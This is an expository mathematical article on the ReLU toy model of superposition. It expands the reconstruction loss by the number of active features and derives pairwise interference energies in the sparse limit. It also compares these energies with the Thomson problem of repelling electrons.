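# Pairwise interference energies in the sparse limit of the ReLU toy model of superposition

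## The toy model and the two costs it balances

The ReLU toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that can store more quantities than it has hidden units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to aid interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input, which makes this study much harder. One explanation is that a network gives each property its own direction in the space of a layer's activity, and fits in more directions than the layer has neurons by letting them overlap. This is called superposition.

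The explanation is hard to check in real networks because nobody has a list of the properties they store, whereas in the toy model the researcher chooses them. For this reason, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used the toy model to validate a measure of superposition before applying it to a language model. But Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

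### The data and the network

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, called features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The formulas are simpler in terms of the activation probability $p = 1 - S$, the chance that a feature is non-zero. Features are independent and, in the basic case, all have the same $p$. With 20 features and $p = 0.05$, an input has one active feature on average. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural.

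The network compresses the $n$ features into $m$ hidden dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuilds them. Such a network is an autoencoder. It works in two steps:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Column $i$, written $W_i$, is the feature vector of feature $i$, the direction that represents it in the hidden space. If only feature 3 is active, with value 0.7, the hidden vector $h$ is $0.7\,W_3$. If several features are active, $h$ is the sum of their contributions. The second step multiplies $h$ by $W^T$, so output $i$ starts as the inner product of $h$ and $W_i$. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix in both steps, an arrangement called tied weights, to make clear which direction belongs to which feature. The network then adds a constant $b_i$, the bias, to each output and applies the ReLU, which leaves positive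 numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Written out for a single output, the two steps combine into

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(l_i x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij} x_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $l_i = \|W_i\|^2$ is the squared length of a feature vector and $a_{ij} = W_i \cdot W_j$ is the overlap of two of them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the expression in the same way, into a signal from the feature itself and an interference term from all the others. The overlap is zero when two feature vectors are orthogonal, that is, at right angles, and neither feature then disturbs the other. Since only lengths and overlaps appear in the formula, rotating all the feature vectors together changes nothing. What matters is their arrangement relative to one another.

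Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the average squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2\Big].$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, included because some properties of an input matter more to a task than others. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call minimising this squared error the mainstream approach to such models. They study a less demanding criterion, under which the output only has to be non-zero in the right places.

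### Sharing a dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension, so each feature vector is a single number. With $W = [1, 0]$, the model stores the first feature exactly and discards the second. With $W = [1, -1]$, the hidden value is the first feature's activity minus the second's. Elhage and colleagues call two features stored as exactly opposite vectors an antipodal pair. Here both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is $-1$.

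Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the next case up with colours. They represent three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so every overlap is $-1/2$. A dark red with (red, green, blue) values of $(1/3, 0, 0)$ then has the same hidden vector as a salmon with values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, because the green and blue contributions cancel two thirds of the red, so no decoder can tell these colours apart. If at most two of the three features are ever active, however, the salmon cannot occur, and each hidden vector belongs to exactly one colour.

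Sparse data therefore let a network store extra features in superposition. Superposition is usefully defined as storing more features than the network has hidden dimensions, so that some of their vectors must overlap. Prieto and colleagues add a condition of recoverability, which requires that some decoder can reconstruct each of the overlapping features to within a small fixed error. Elhage and colleagues at one point define superposition by the condition that $W^T W$ has no inverse. That definition is too broad, because the condition holds for every network with fewer hidden dimensions than features, including one that stores $m$ features at right angles and ignores the rest.

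### Without the ReLU, extra features never pay

Removing the ReLU leaves a linear network, $x' = W^T W x + b$, whose loss has a short closed form. As Prieto and colleagues note, the best bias for a given $W$ is $b = (\mathrm{Id} - W^T W)\,\mathbb{E}[x]$, with $\mathrm{Id}$ the identity matrix. With this bias the network in effect operates on the deviation of each feature from its mean, $d_i = x_i - p/2$. The error in output $j$ is then

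$$(1 - l_j)\,d_j - \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}\, d_i.$$

The deviations are independent and average to zero, so when one squares this expression and takes the average, every product of two different deviations disappears. What remains is

$$L_{\text{linear}} = v\Big[\sum_i I_i (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, a_{ij}^2\Big], \qquad v = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4},$$

where $v$ is the variance of one feature. Elhage and colleagues give the part in brackets, which they obtained for Gaussian inputs by adapting a result on deep linear networks. The short derivation here needs only independence and equal variances.

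The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, has one term for each feature. A feature that the network drops has $l_i = 0$ and adds its full importance to the sum, while a feature stored at length 1 adds nothing. The second sum is the interference, the loss from overlaps between features. Each pair of features $i$ and $j$ appears in it twice, once for the error that $i$ causes in $j$ and once for the reverse.

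The activation probability enters only through the common factor $v$, so the best $W$ is the same for rare features as for frequent ones. Elhage and colleagues also found that their trained linear model stored the $m$ most important features whatever the sparsity. In a model with $n = 20$ and $m = 5$ that behaved the same way, $W^T W$ was an identity matrix on the stored features and zero elsewhere. The bias was zero for the stored features and equal to the expected value for the dropped ones, as the formula for the best bias predicts.

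A pairwise repulsion is already present at this stage. Elhage and colleagues adapted the result from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which shows that gradient descent in a linear network follows an energy function of this same two-part form. The paper describes the second part as a "symmetric, pairwise repulsive force" that drives the network's connection vectors towards right angles. Because the penalty $a_{ij}^2$ ignores the sign of the overlap, it is the same for two feature vectors that point in opposite directions as for two that coincide, and it is zero only when they are orthogonal.

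In $m$ dimensions at most $m$ non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal, which suggests why a linear network should stop at $m$ features. It does not settle the matter, since a small overlap might be worth accepting for the sake of an extra feature. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, close the gap with a few lines of algebra. Suppose all importances equal 1, and write $A = W^T W$. The bracket in the linear loss is then the sum of the squared entries of $\mathrm{Id} - A$, which is

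$$n - \mathrm{tr}(2A - A^2) = n - \sum_k (2\lambda_k - \lambda_k^2),$$

with $\lambda_k$ the eigenvalues of $A$. Because $W$ has only $m$ rows, at most $m$ of these eigenvalues differ from zero. Each contributes $2\lambda - \lambda^2 = 1 - (1 - \lambda)^2$, which is never more than 1. The bracket therefore cannot fall below $n - m$. Storing $m$ features as orthogonal unit vectors and dropping the others reaches that value exactly.

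When all features matter equally, the bound allows superposition to match the orthogonal solution but not beat it. For two features in one dimension, the orthogonal solution $W = [1, 0]$ gives a bracket of 1, and the antipodal pair $W = [1, -1]$ gives 2. Shrinking the antipodal vectors to length $1/\sqrt{2}$ brings the bracket back to 1, since each feature then contributes $1/4$ and the interference contributes $1/2$. If the feature ranked $m$ is strictly more important than the next one, there is no tie, and the best linear network stores only the top $m$ features, orthogonally.

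Minimising squared error with a linear autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For a single hidden dimension, *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates this result and adds that separate encoder and decoder weights would do no better, so tying the weights does not cause the limit. The limit does depend on the form of the loss. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein (2025) trained a linear network on the error in one target feature only, ignoring false signals in all the other outputs, and fitted dozens of features into two dimensions.

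### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU back in place and the bias at zero, the antipodal pair $W = [1, -1]$ stores two features in one dimension and reconstructs them perfectly when only one is active. Suppose the first feature has value 0.9 and the second is inactive. The hidden value is 0.9, and multiplying by $W^T$ gives $(0.9, -0.9)$. A linear network would output this vector, with a squared error of 0.81 on the second feature. The ReLU turns the $-0.9$ into 0, so the output $(0.9, 0)$ matches the input exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition Simplified by Hand*, an online explainer, works through the same numbers in a three-feature model. If only the second feature is active, the signs swap and the reconstruction is again perfect.

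Reconstruction error returns when both features are active. An input of $(0.9, 0.4)$ gives a hidden value of 0.5, the same as an input of $(0.5, 0)$, so the network outputs $(0.5, 0)$ and each feature is off by 0.4. If both features have the value 1, the hidden value is zero and the network outputs $(0, 0)$.

The sign of the overlap now matters as well. If the two vectors had pointed the same way, the silent feature would have received $+0.9$, and the ReLU would have passed the false signal on. Negative overlaps add no loss as long as the receiving feature is silent and only one other feature is active, whereas positive overlaps still add some. A negative bias can also remove small positive signals by pushing them below zero before the ReLU acts, but it lowers the output of the active feature too.

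Other functions have this effect too. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed networks that raise each output to an odd power $r$ instead of applying a ReLU, on inputs that can be positive or negative. When features are rare enough and numerous enough, the largest possible reduction in loss grows in proportion to $m^r$, compared with $m$ for any network whose feature vectors do not overlap.

This freedom makes the loss harder to analyze. The linear loss separates into terms for single features and pairs for every $p$, but the ReLU loss does not, because the signals arriving at an output add up before the ReLU is applied. The penalty for a pair therefore depends on which other features are active. Suppose an inactive feature receives $+0.3$ from one active feature and $-0.5$ from another. The first alone would cause a squared error of 0.09, and the second alone would cause none. Together they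 sum to $-0.2$, which the ReLU maps to zero, so there is no error.

Rarity limits how often this happens. Roe and Goldstein calculate that with five features and $p = 0.05$, about 20 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2 per cent have more, so roughly nine in ten non-empty inputs have only one. That share rises as $p$ falls. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the gain from storing a feature and the interference between an active feature and a silent one both shrink in proportion to $p$, while the interference between two active features shrinks in proportion to $p^2$.

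Elhage and colleagues noticed that the loss on inputs with a single active feature is "vaguely similar" to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their mutual repulsion. If the similarity holds, one could predict how a trained network arranges its features by finding the lowest-energy arrangement of repelling points. When does the loss of the ReLU model reduce to a sum over pairs of feature vectors, and does training find the arrangements that minimise that sum?

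## Expanding the loss by the number of active features

The ReLU loss does not split into single features and pairs at every $p$, but it does split exactly according to which features are active. Write $\ell(x) = \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$ for the error on one input, and let $A$ be the set of features that are non-zero in that input. Because the features are independent, a particular set $A$ with $|A|$ members occurs with probability $p^{|A|}(1-p)^{n-|A|}$. Once $A$ is fixed, only the sizes of the active values remain random. Let $\Lambda_A$ be the average of $\ell$ over those sizes. Averaging over all $2^n$ sets then gives

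$$L = \sum_{A} p^{|A|}(1-p)^{n-|A|}\,\Lambda_A .$$

This expansion is exact. The $\Lambda_A$ depend on $W$ and $b$ but not on the activation probability $p$, which enters only through the weights that multiply them.

If the features are not independent, the same sum holds with different weights. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner start one of their proofs by fixing the set of active features in this way, so their result holds for any distribution over these sets. They show that a network with their power activation can lower the loss by at most a constant times $m$, provided the active values follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution.

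Elhage and colleagues write the expansion grouped by the number $k$ of active features:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + \dots + p^n L_n, \qquad L_k = \sum_{|A|=k} \Lambda_A .$$

They describe $L_k$ as the loss on an input with $k$ active features, which sounds like an average. An average would have to be multiplied by a binomial coefficient, the number of sets of size $k$. But their written-out $L_1$ is a sum over all $n$ features, so the formula is right if $L_k$ is read as a sum. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies networks trained to recover features from another network's activity, includes both the factor $n$ and the sum over the $n$ features, so it counts every one-active set $n$ times. The extra factor does not move the minimum in the sparse limit, because it multiplies the whole one-active term, but it would distort any comparison of that term with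 $L_0$ or $L_2$.

### From the grouped sum to a power series

The grouped form is not yet a power series in $p$, because the factors $(1-p)$ have powers of $p$ hidden in them. Multiplying out $p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1$, for instance, produces a second-order term $-(n-1)p^2 L_1$. Inclusion and exclusion collects these pieces. For each set $B$, define $\Delta_B$ as the part of $\Lambda_B$ that the smaller sets inside $B$ do not account for:

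$$\Delta_B = \sum_{C \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B|-|C|}\,\Lambda_C .$$

Then $\Lambda_A$ is the sum of $\Delta_B$ over all $B$ contained in $A$. Put this into the identity, and each $\Delta_B$ appears once for every active set that contains $B$. The total probability of those sets is just the chance that all members of $B$ are active, whatever the other features do, and that chance is $p^{|B|}$. The factors of $(1-p)$ are gone:

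$$L = \sum_B p^{|B|}\Delta_B = \Lambda_\varnothing + p\sum_i\big(\Lambda_i - \Lambda_\varnothing\big) + p^2\sum_{i<j}\big(\Lambda_{ij} - \Lambda_i - \Lambda_j + \Lambda_\varnothing\big) + \dots$$

The series ends at $p^n$, so it too is exact.

If no bias is positive, $\Lambda_\varnothing$ is zero, as the next subsection shows. The coefficient of $p^2$ is then the error when $i$ and $j$ are active together, minus the errors that each causes alone. This excess can be negative. In the earlier example, where a signal of $-0.5$ cancels one of $+0.3$, it is $-0.09$.

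For a linear network the series stops at $p^2$. The squared error is a quadratic function of the input, so each term involves at most two input values and no contribution requires three active features. This is why the linear loss has the factor $p/3 - p^2/4$, with no higher powers of $p$. The ReLU's kink makes the error only piecewise quadratic, so higher powers can appear.

### No active features: a penalty on positive biases

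When every feature is silent, the hidden vector is zero and output $i$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)$. The error is therefore

$$\Lambda_\varnothing = \sum_i I_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i)^2,$$

which is zero unless some bias is positive.

In sparse data nearly all inputs are empty, so this penalty has a weight close to 1, while every other term has a weight of order $p$ or less. A positive bias of size $\beta$ costs about $\beta^2$ on the empty inputs and can gain at most something proportional to $p\beta$ on the rest. The best positive bias is thus of order $p$, and what it earns is of order $p^2$. A dropped feature with importance 1 shows this exactly. With $W_i = 0$ and $b_i = \beta \geq 0$, its loss is

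$$(1-p)\,\beta^2 + p\int_0^1 (x-\beta)^2\,dx = \frac{p}{3} - p\beta + \beta^2 ,$$

with its minimum at $\beta = p/2$, where the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$.

At leading order one can therefore take every bias to be zero or negative. The first term of the series then vanishes and

$$L = p\sum_i \Lambda_i + O(p^2).$$

A network that stores no features, with $W = 0$ and $b = 0$, has a loss of exactly $\tfrac{p}{3}\sum_i I_i$. Storing features can reduce this loss by at most an amount of order $p$, so the inputs with one active feature determine the arrangement when $p$ is small.

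### One active feature, two vectors

Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with value $x$. The hidden vector is $xW_i$. Output $i$ receives $l_i x + b_i$, and every silent output $j$ receives $a_{ij}x + b_j$. The average error is

$$\Lambda_i = I_i\int_0^1\big(x - \mathrm{ReLU}(l_i x + b_i)\big)^2dx \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} I_j\int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{ij}x + b_j)^2\,dx .$$

The first integral is the error in reconstructing feature $i$ itself, and it depends only on the length of $W_i$ and the bias $b_i$. Each integral in the sum is the interference that feature $i$ causes in one silent feature $j$, and it contains the overlap $a_{ij}$. It is weighted by $I_j$, the importance of the silent feature, because the error occurs in that feature's output.

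Summing $\Lambda_i$ over all $i$ gives the $L_1$ of Elhage and colleagues. They then set $x = 1$ to show the similarity to the linear loss. With all biases at zero, this changes only the scale, because every term is proportional to $x^2$, which averages $1/3$. With non-zero biases, the loss at $x = 1$ and the average loss are different functions and may have different minima.

The word "pairwise" suggests two features firing at once, but the pair overlaps at order $p$ come from inputs with one active feature. The pair consists of the active feature and a silent one. With two active features, a silent output already receives $a_{ik}x_i + a_{jk}x_j + b_k$, which involves three feature vectors. In general:

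| Active features | Number of such sets | Vectors that affect an active output | Vectors that affect a silent output | Lowest power of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no active outputs | 0 (bias only) | $p^0$ |
| 1 | $n$ | 1 | 2 | $p$ |
| 2 | $n(n-1)/2$ | 2 | 3 | $p^2$ |
| $k$ | $\binom{n}{k}$ | $k$ | $k+1$ | $p^k$ |

With five features, there are five sets with one active feature. Each contributes one reconstruction term for the active feature and four interference terms, so the sum has 20 interference terms for 10 pairs. Every pair appears twice, once with each member active. Each of the ten sets with two active features has three outputs for inactive features, which gives 30 terms that each involve three feature vectors.

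This count depends on the toy model's loss, which compares each output with its own feature. A sparse autoencoder has the hidden vector itself as its target. In the setting of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, where the autoencoder's weights match the true feature vectors, the error with only feature $u$ active is proportional to

$$\Big\|W_u - \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{iu})\,W_i\Big\|^2 .$$

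Squaring the sum produces products of $a_{iu}$, $a_{ju}$ and $a_{ij}$, so three vectors interact even though only one feature is active. The sparse limit still applies in this case, but it does not give a sum over pairs.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same truncation to a wider family of sparse dictionary learning methods, keeping only the one-active terms and bounding the rest by a multiple of $p^2$. Each remaining term is weighted by the probability that feature $d$ fires alone times the mean square of its value. The mean square factors out for a ReLU because the paper omits biases; with a bias, the error no longer scales with $x^2$. The truncation also requires features to fire independently, or nearly so. Two features that always fire together are both active with probability $p$, not $p^2$,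 and the one-active terms leave them out entirely.

### The one-active limit

Dividing the loss by $p$ and letting $p$ go to zero leaves $\sum_i \Lambda_i$. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) get the same function, up to a constant factor, by using inputs that always have exactly one active feature. They draw each input by picking one of the $n$ coordinate axes uniformly, then a length uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss on these data is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Lambda_i$, and they derive a closed formula for it by carrying out the integrals above.

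Their distribution is what remains of the original data when one discards the empty inputs and then lets $p$ go to zero. Given that an input is not empty, the chance that feature $i$ alone is active is

$$\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac1n ,$$

and the chance of two or more active features goes to zero. The original loss and the loss on non-empty inputs, $L_{\text{ne}}$, are related by

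$$L = (1-p)^n\,\Lambda_\varnothing + \big(1-(1-p)^n\big)\,L_{\text{ne}} .$$

If no bias is positive, the first term is zero and the two losses differ only by the constant factor $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about $np$ for small $p$. Discarding the empty inputs removes the factor of $p$, so the loss tends to a fixed number instead of zero as $p \to 0$. Among networks without positive biases, the same network minimizes both losses.

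The factor matters in practice because an empty input produces no error and no gradient in a network whose biases are all negative. With six features and $p = 0.007$, about 96 per cent of inputs are empty. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained networks with six features and two hidden dimensions at this and larger values of $p$. They first drew every entry independently, but found their results confusing and switched to inputs with at least one non-zero entry.

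Inputs with at least one active feature can be generated by discarding the empty inputs, or by switching on one feature at random and drawing the remaining $n-1$ independently. The two methods agree only in the limit $p \to 0$. For small $p$, discarding the empty inputs leaves a share of about $(n-1)p/2$ with two active features. Forcing one feature on doubles that share to about $(n-1)p$, because either member of a pair $\{i,j\}$ can be the forced one. Comparing an experiment with the $p^2$ term therefore requires knowing which method produced the inputs.

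Discarding the empty inputs changes the result for positive biases. Chen and colleagues found that a feature with a zero vector can have any negative bias at a critical point of their loss (a point where the gradient vanishes), or else a bias of exactly $1/(2n)$. The positive value follows from the dropped-feature calculation above, with $p$ replaced by $1/n$, the probability that each feature is active in their data. The best constant output is then $1/(2n)$, which lowers the loss by $1/(4n^2)$. For six features in two dimensions, they list a loss of 0.06874 when five feature vectors form a regular pentagon and the sixth feature is dropped with a negative bias, and 0.06180 when its bias is positive. The difference is 0.0069, or $1/144$, matching the formula. On the original data, the corresponding positive bias would lower the loss by only $p^2/4$. The total loss is of order $p$, so the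 relative advantage disappears as $p$ goes to zero. The difference between the two pentagons is therefore specific to the limit distribution and does not apply to very sparse data in general.

### The antipodal pair, worked in full

With two features in one hidden dimension, there are four active sets: neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both. Gerraty's short talk *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (2023) used this split to compute the exact loss of the network without biases. We set both importances to 1 and take $W = [1, -1]$.

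The empty input gives no error, so $\Lambda_\varnothing = 0$. Inputs with one active feature give none either, as before, so $\Lambda_1 = \Lambda_2 = 0$. When both are active, each feature is off by the smaller of the two values, like the 0.4 in the earlier example, so the total squared error is $2\min(x_1,x_2)^2$. The smaller of two uniform values has density $2(1-t)$, and

$$\Lambda_{12} = 2\int_0^1 t^2\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 4\Big(\frac13-\frac14\Big) = \frac13 .$$

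The loss of the antipodal pair is therefore exactly $p^2/3$. Its coefficient of $p$ is zero, the lowest possible value. The $p^2$ term comes entirely from the errors the two features cause in each other when both are active, because there is no third feature for them to affect.

We can compute the same four averages for two alternatives, which are to store one feature and drop the other, or to give both features the same vector. All biases are again zero.

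| $W$ | $\Lambda_1$ | $\Lambda_2$ | $\Lambda_{12}$ | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[1,\,0]$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $p/3$ |
| $[1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2]$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| $[1,\,-1]$ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | $p^2/3$ |

At $p = 0.05$ the loss is 0.0167 for dropping a feature, 0.0160 for the shared vector and 0.0008 for the antipodal pair. The first two losses have a first-order term of $p/3$, so they are much larger than the third when $p$ is small. The shared vector improves on dropping a feature only at second order, because its advantage comes from inputs where both features are active, which are rare.

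Length 1 is not quite the best choice for the antipodal pair. Let both vectors have squared length $l$, so that $W = [\sqrt l, -\sqrt l]$. A feature that is active alone comes out as $l x$, which gives $\Lambda_1 = \Lambda_2 = (1-l)^2/3$. For two active features the same kind of integral gives $\Lambda_{12} = \tfrac23 - \tfrac l2 + \tfrac{l^2}{6}$. The series is then

$$L = \frac{2p}{3}(1-l)^2 + p^2\Big(\frac{5l}{6} - \frac{l^2}{2}\Big),$$

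and setting its derivative in $l$ to zero gives

$$l = \frac{8-5p}{8-6p} \approx 1 + \frac p8 .$$

This agrees with Gerraty's critical point. The first-order term sets the length to 1, and the second-order term increases it slightly because a longer vector makes up for some of the cancellation when both features are active. The increase lowers the loss only at third order, from $p^2/3$ to $p^2/3 - p^3/(96-72p)$.

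Gerraty also found where the antipodal pair stops being the best solution. Its loss equals the shared vector's loss, $p/3 - p^2/4$, at $S \approx 0.418$, or $p \approx 0.582$, and is lower when $p$ is smaller.

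## The repulsion between two features when biases are zero

Setting every bias to zero turns the one-active loss into a simple function of the overlaps. When only feature $i$ is active, with value $x$, output $j$ is wrong by $a_{ij}x$ if the overlap is positive and by nothing otherwise. With $I_j = 1$, the average squared error over $x$ uniform between 0 and 1 is

$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{ij}x)^2\,dx = \tfrac13\max(a_{ij},0)^2 .$$

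Feature $i$ is active alone with probability close to $p$, so it adds $\tfrac p3\max(a_{ij},0)^2$ to the loss. Feature $j$ causes the same error in output $i$ when it is active alone, so the pair adds $\tfrac{2p}{3}\max(a_{ij},0)^2$ in total.

Each feature also has an own-reconstruction cost, which at zero bias is $\tfrac p3(1-l_i)^2$. This is zero for a vector of length 1 and $p/3$ for a dropped feature. If a network stores $s$ features as unit vectors and drops the other $n-s$, its loss is

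$$L = \frac p3\,(n-s) + \frac{2p}{3}\sum_{i<j}\max(a_{ij},0)^2 + O(p^2),$$

where the sum runs over pairs of stored features and is, with its coefficient, the pair energy. Two vectors 60 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.5, so they cost $p/6$, half as much as dropping a feature.

The closed formula that Chen and colleagues derived for the one-active limit gives the same coefficient, with $1/n$ in place of $p$. At zero bias, each positive overlap contributes $a_{ij}^2$, each negative overlap contributes nothing, and each feature contributes $(1-l_i)^2$. The sum is multiplied by $1/(3n)$.

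### The force between two unit vectors

Unit vectors are points on a sphere, and the overlap of two of them is $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The pair energy is then

$$U(\theta) = \begin{cases}\tfrac{2p}{3}\cos^2\theta & \theta < 90^\circ\\ 0 & \theta \ge 90^\circ\end{cases}$$

and the force that pushes the points apart is its negative slope,

$$F(\theta) = -\frac{dU}{d\theta} = \frac{2p}{3}\sin 2\theta \qquad (\theta < 90^\circ).$$

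Two unit feature vectors exert no force on each other when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Below 90 degrees they repel, with a force that is greatest at 45 degrees and falls to zero at 0 and 90 degrees. At 45 degrees, interference between the pair adds exactly $p/3$ to the loss, the same amount as dropping a feature. At smaller angles, the loss is higher than it would be if the model stored one feature and dropped the other.

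The force vanishes at contact because the energy has a maximum there. Two vectors that coincide exactly stay together, although the slightest separation starts to drive them apart. The word "force" needs some care here, since gradient descent moves a vector at a speed proportional to the slope and has no inertia. For two vectors held at length 1, with $t$ the learning rate times the number of steps, small steps of gradient descent give

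$$\tan\theta(t) = \tan\theta(0)\; e^{8pt/3}.$$

A pair that starts 1 degree apart reaches 45 degrees at $t \approx 1.5/p$ and takes as long again to reach 89 degrees. The angle approaches 90 degrees but never exceeds it, so a pair on its own ends up orthogonal rather than antipodal. Only other vectors or the terms of order $p^2$ can push two vectors more than 90 degrees apart.

The curvature of the energy jumps at 90 degrees, from $4p/3$ just below to zero just above, so reducing the angle from 90 degrees raises the energy but increasing it does not. Chen and colleagues encountered this jump at the two-dimensional square, whose neighbouring vectors are orthogonal. Their loss function is analytic (equal to its power series) near many of the important two-dimensional arrangements, but not near the square.

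With more than two vectors, the forces on each vector add. Only neighbours within 90 degrees of a vector repel it, and the forces from neighbours on opposite sides can balance, holding it in place.

### Unequal features

The coefficient $2p/3$ assumes that all features are alike. If feature $i$ has its own activation probability $p_i$ and its own distribution of values, the cost of a pair becomes

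$$\big(p_i\,I_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2] + p_j\,I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]\big)\max(a_{ij},0)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$ is the average over inputs in which feature $i$ is active. Uniform values give $1/3$ and bring back the earlier formula. Each feature's activation probability multiplies the importance of the other feature.

This crossing matters when the features differ a lot. For example, suppose a frequent feature has $p_1 = 0.02$ and a rare one has $p_2 = 0.002$, both with uniform values. If the rare feature has importance 10 and the frequent one importance 1, the coefficient is $(0.2 + 0.002)/3 \approx 0.067$. Swapping the importances lowers it to $(0.02+0.02)/3 \approx 0.013$. The repulsion is strongest when a frequent feature sends false signals into the output of a feature with high importance.

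The distribution of values has less influence. An exponential distribution with the same mean as the uniform one has $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1/2$, which multiplies both the interference loss and the own-reconstruction losses by 1.5. If all features share a distribution, the best arrangement at zero bias is the same for every distribution with a finite mean square. A power law has a finite mean square only if its density falls faster than $x^{-3}$.

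The advantage of antipodal pairs depends on the feature values being non-negative. If $x$ were negative as often as positive, a negative overlap would also produce a positive signal half the time, and the average interference would be $\tfrac12 a_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ for overlaps of either sign.

With equal importances and uniform values, the coefficient is $(p_i+p_j)/3$. It depends on the sum of the activation probabilities, whereas the electric repulsion between two particles is proportional to the product of their charges and vanishes if either charge is zero. A feature $j$ that is almost never active still gets the full false signal from a frequent neighbour, but storing it reduces the loss by at most $p_j/3$. A network should therefore drop rare features first.

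An experiment by Elhage and colleagues supports these weights. They trained networks with five equally important features and two hidden dimensions at $p = 0.05$, where the vectors form a regular pentagon, and then changed the activation probability of one feature. When they made it more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below some probability the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. The loss curves of the two arrangements crossed at that probability.

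The pair energy reproduces the direction of both shifts. For unit vectors and zero biases, doubling one feature's activation probability widens the gaps on either side of it from 72 to about 77 degrees. But the pair energy predicts the collapse too early. Let the odd feature have activation probability $qp$. The regular pentagon has loss $\tfrac p3(0.764 + 0.191q)$, and two antipodal pairs with the odd feature dropped have loss $\tfrac p3 q$. The two are equal at $q \approx 0.94$, so the pentagon should collapse almost as soon as the feature becomes rarer than the rest. The trained pentagons deformed visibly before collapsing because their negative biases and longer vectors lowered the pentagon's loss.

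### Electrons on a sphere

In the problem that the physicist J. J. Thomson posed in 1904, the energy of each pair of electrons is one over the distance between them. Two points on a unit sphere are a distance $\rho = \sqrt{2-2a}$ apart, where $a$ is their overlap, so both energies can be written in either variable. In terms of distance, the energy of two features is proportional to

$$\max\big(1-\tfrac12\rho^2,\,0\big)^2 ,$$

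which decreases steadily up to $\rho = \sqrt2$, the distance at 90 degrees, and is zero from there on. Mathematicians speak of a generalised Thomson problem when some other decreasing function of distance replaces $1/\rho$, and the ReLU energy qualifies if the function may also stay level.

The table sets the ReLU energy, without its coefficient, beside three others.

| Pair energy | Formula | At 0° | At 45° | At 90° | At 180° | Force greatest at |
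|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, zero bias | $\max(a,0)^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 45° |
| Electrons (Coulomb) | $1/\sqrt{2-2a}$ | infinite | 1.31 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0° |
| Linear network | $a^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 45° and 135° |
| Cubic activation | $a^6$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 24° and 156° |

Two feature vectors do not interact when the angle between them is at least 90 degrees, so the pair energy is flat over large regions. They can also coincide at a finite energy. Electrons, by contrast, repel each other at every distance, and the repulsion grows without limit as they approach contact. Three electrons on a circle settle into an equilateral triangle, whereas three feature vectors in two dimensions have zero energy whenever all the gaps between them are at least 90 degrees. The equilateral triangle is only one such arrangement, so any preference for it has to come from the terms of order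 $p^2$.

For the linear network the coefficient of $a^2$ is also $2p/3$ at leading order, so the ReLU removes the half of the energy that comes from negative overlaps and leaves the rest unchanged. The linear energy rises again beyond 90 degrees, so it is not a repulsion in Thomson's sense. Mathematicians call it the frame potential, and Sheriff and Chatterjee (2017), in *On a frame theoretic measure of quality of LTI systems*, use it to assess how easily one can steer a control system. They write the force on a vector $u$ from a vector $v$ as $2(u\cdot v)(u-v)$. For unit vectors, its component along the sphere has size $\sin 2\theta$, as in the ReLU model. The force repels vectors at acute angles and attracts them at obtuse ones.

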